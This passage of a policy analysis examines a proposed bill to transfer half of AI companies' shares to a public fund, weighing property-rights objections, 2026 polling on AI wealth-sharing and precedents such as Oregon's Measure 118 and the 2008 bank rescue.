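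Congress has since accepted public shareholding on a smaller scale. In 2001 it allowed the retirement system for railway workers to invest in private shares through a trust. Railway unions choose three of the trustees, railway companies choose three, and those six choose the seventh. The law passed with support from both parties, partly because the unions and companies had asked for it. The Sanders bill has no such backing from AI companies, and its commissioners would have a much more political job. A fund that bought a broad range of shares and could not interfere in companies would meet more of Hoover's objections, though it would not satisfy Sanders.

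### Whether half the shares belong to somebody else

The property-rights objection is political as well as constitutional. AI companies belong partly to ordinary savers, who may own shares through a retirement fund without having chosen them. Suppose the translator has $100,000 in such a fund, and the AI businesses covered by the bill make up a fifth of it. If the government took half of those businesses, she would lose about $10,000. A dividend of $1,023 a year would take nearly ten years to repay her, so she would have good reason to oppose the plan if she were close to retirement.

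Supporters can reply that most people would gain overall, because share ownership is so unequal. Someone with $5,000 in the same kind of fund would lose $500 and recover it within six months. They can add that every tax takes private property, and that AI companies built their products partly on knowledge they did not pay for. These replies make a reasonable case for a large tax but are less effective against the fear of further levies, and The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists chilled investment among the main objections. A tax on profits would raise money more slowly but give opponents far fewer grounds for objection.

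### What the polls found

The public seems far more willing than Congress. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults by the research firm Verasight, 69% supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. When the question named Sanders, support fell to 64%, but the share who strongly supported the plan rose by three points. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that Verasight's chief executive, Ben Leff, described the results as bipartisan support for sharing AI's gains.

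Support looks weaker when people can choose among several policies. In a separate survey of 1,000 adults on 3–8 June, Verasight asked people to tick any of seven ideas they would want policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gives the results:

| Policy | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | 39.9% |
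| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks for data centres | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan payments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The dividend was the most popular idea, but its lead over retraining is within the 3.1-point margin of error. People could choose as many ideas as they liked, and six in ten did not choose the dividend. This result doesn't contradict the 69%, because the question described a tax rather than a transfer of shares. But it suggests that many people who would accept an AI fund if asked about one would not propose it themselves.

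Other polls had similar results. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found in July that 74% of voters supported a tax on AI companies to pay for job training, and 59% supported one to pay for a universal basic income. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works with Democrats, concluded that voters want protection and fairness but have not given the government a mandate to run the AI industry "or hand out checks".

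People answer differently when the question assumes a different economy. Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes from their answers that people want the gains shared broadly and equally. Job training is little use without jobs, so opposition to cheques might fade if AI took over that much work.

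### Support after opposing arguments

The most demanding test came from CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. With Blue Rose, it tested support for 79 economic policies, including a sovereign wealth fund and "data dividends", among 56,000 people. Respondents read one very short argument for each policy and one against it, then had to choose a side. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so a score of +40 means that 70% supported a policy and 30% opposed it.

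Of the 79 policies, 61 kept more supporters than opponents. The top twelve all scored at least +40, and 48 scored at least +15. Policies for workers and training did significantly better than the other three groups (taxation, income support, and ownership and governance). A sovereign wealth fund belongs to the ownership group and a cash dividend is closest to income support, so neither is in the most popular group. CSAIP also describes taxation and ownership as the least familiar responses to AI's economic effects, which leaves more room for a campaign to change people's minds.

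The results are encouraging for redistribution in general, since most ideas kept public support when presented with an opposing argument. But when the public approves of more than three quarters of the policies on a list, its approval of any one policy is little evidence of what people would give up to get it. CSAIP says the one-sentence arguments give only a first indication of how the policies compare, and warns that a popular policy may be too small for the problem.

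### From a poll to a law

A real campaign would give voters more to consider than the poll's one-sentence question, which asked about a transfer of stock but did not mention retirement savings, lawsuits or companies moving abroad. Schena (2026), a scholar of sovereign wealth funds, writes that creating the fund would require many hard choices. Each choice gives some supporters a reason to withdraw their support. For instance, those who want cash may object if Congress spends the money on health care, and those who distrust Trump may object to his choice of commissioners.

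In 2024, Oregon voted on a dividend funded by large companies. Measure 118 would have added a 3% tax on companies' sales in the state above $25 million and paid every resident about $1,600 a year. Businesses warned that the tax would raise prices, and the Democratic governor opposed it because of its effect on the state budget. More than three quarters of voters rejected it, even though the payment was larger than the Sanders dividend. A levy on AI shares might do better because it would not raise prices as obviously. But Oregon's result shows that voters can reject a promised payment once they hear that the companies might not be the only ones to pay for it.

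AI companies and their investors would have plenty of money for such a campaign. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Party loyalty would also affect support. Naming Sanders once in a question lowered support for the plan by five points, and a campaign would name him every day. If Trump adopted the idea instead, some Republicans would probably come to support it and some Democrats would turn against it.

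Members of Congress also ignore popular policies when few voters will punish them for it. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, but the proposal won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Supporters of an AI fund may be even less likely to base their vote on it, since $1,023 a year is a modest sum and they have never received it. A senator who wants to respond to worries about AI can vote for job training, which is cheaper and more popular and avoids a fight over who owns the companies.

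An emergency could change this quickly. In October 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, four days after the House had voted it down and share prices had plunged. The Treasury received shares in hundreds of banks and eventually made a profit on them, but the law required the proceeds to go towards reducing the public debt, not to citizens. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96–0 for a pandemic relief law that sent most adults $1,200. The government borrowed the money for these payments rather than drawing it from assets that could keep funding them.
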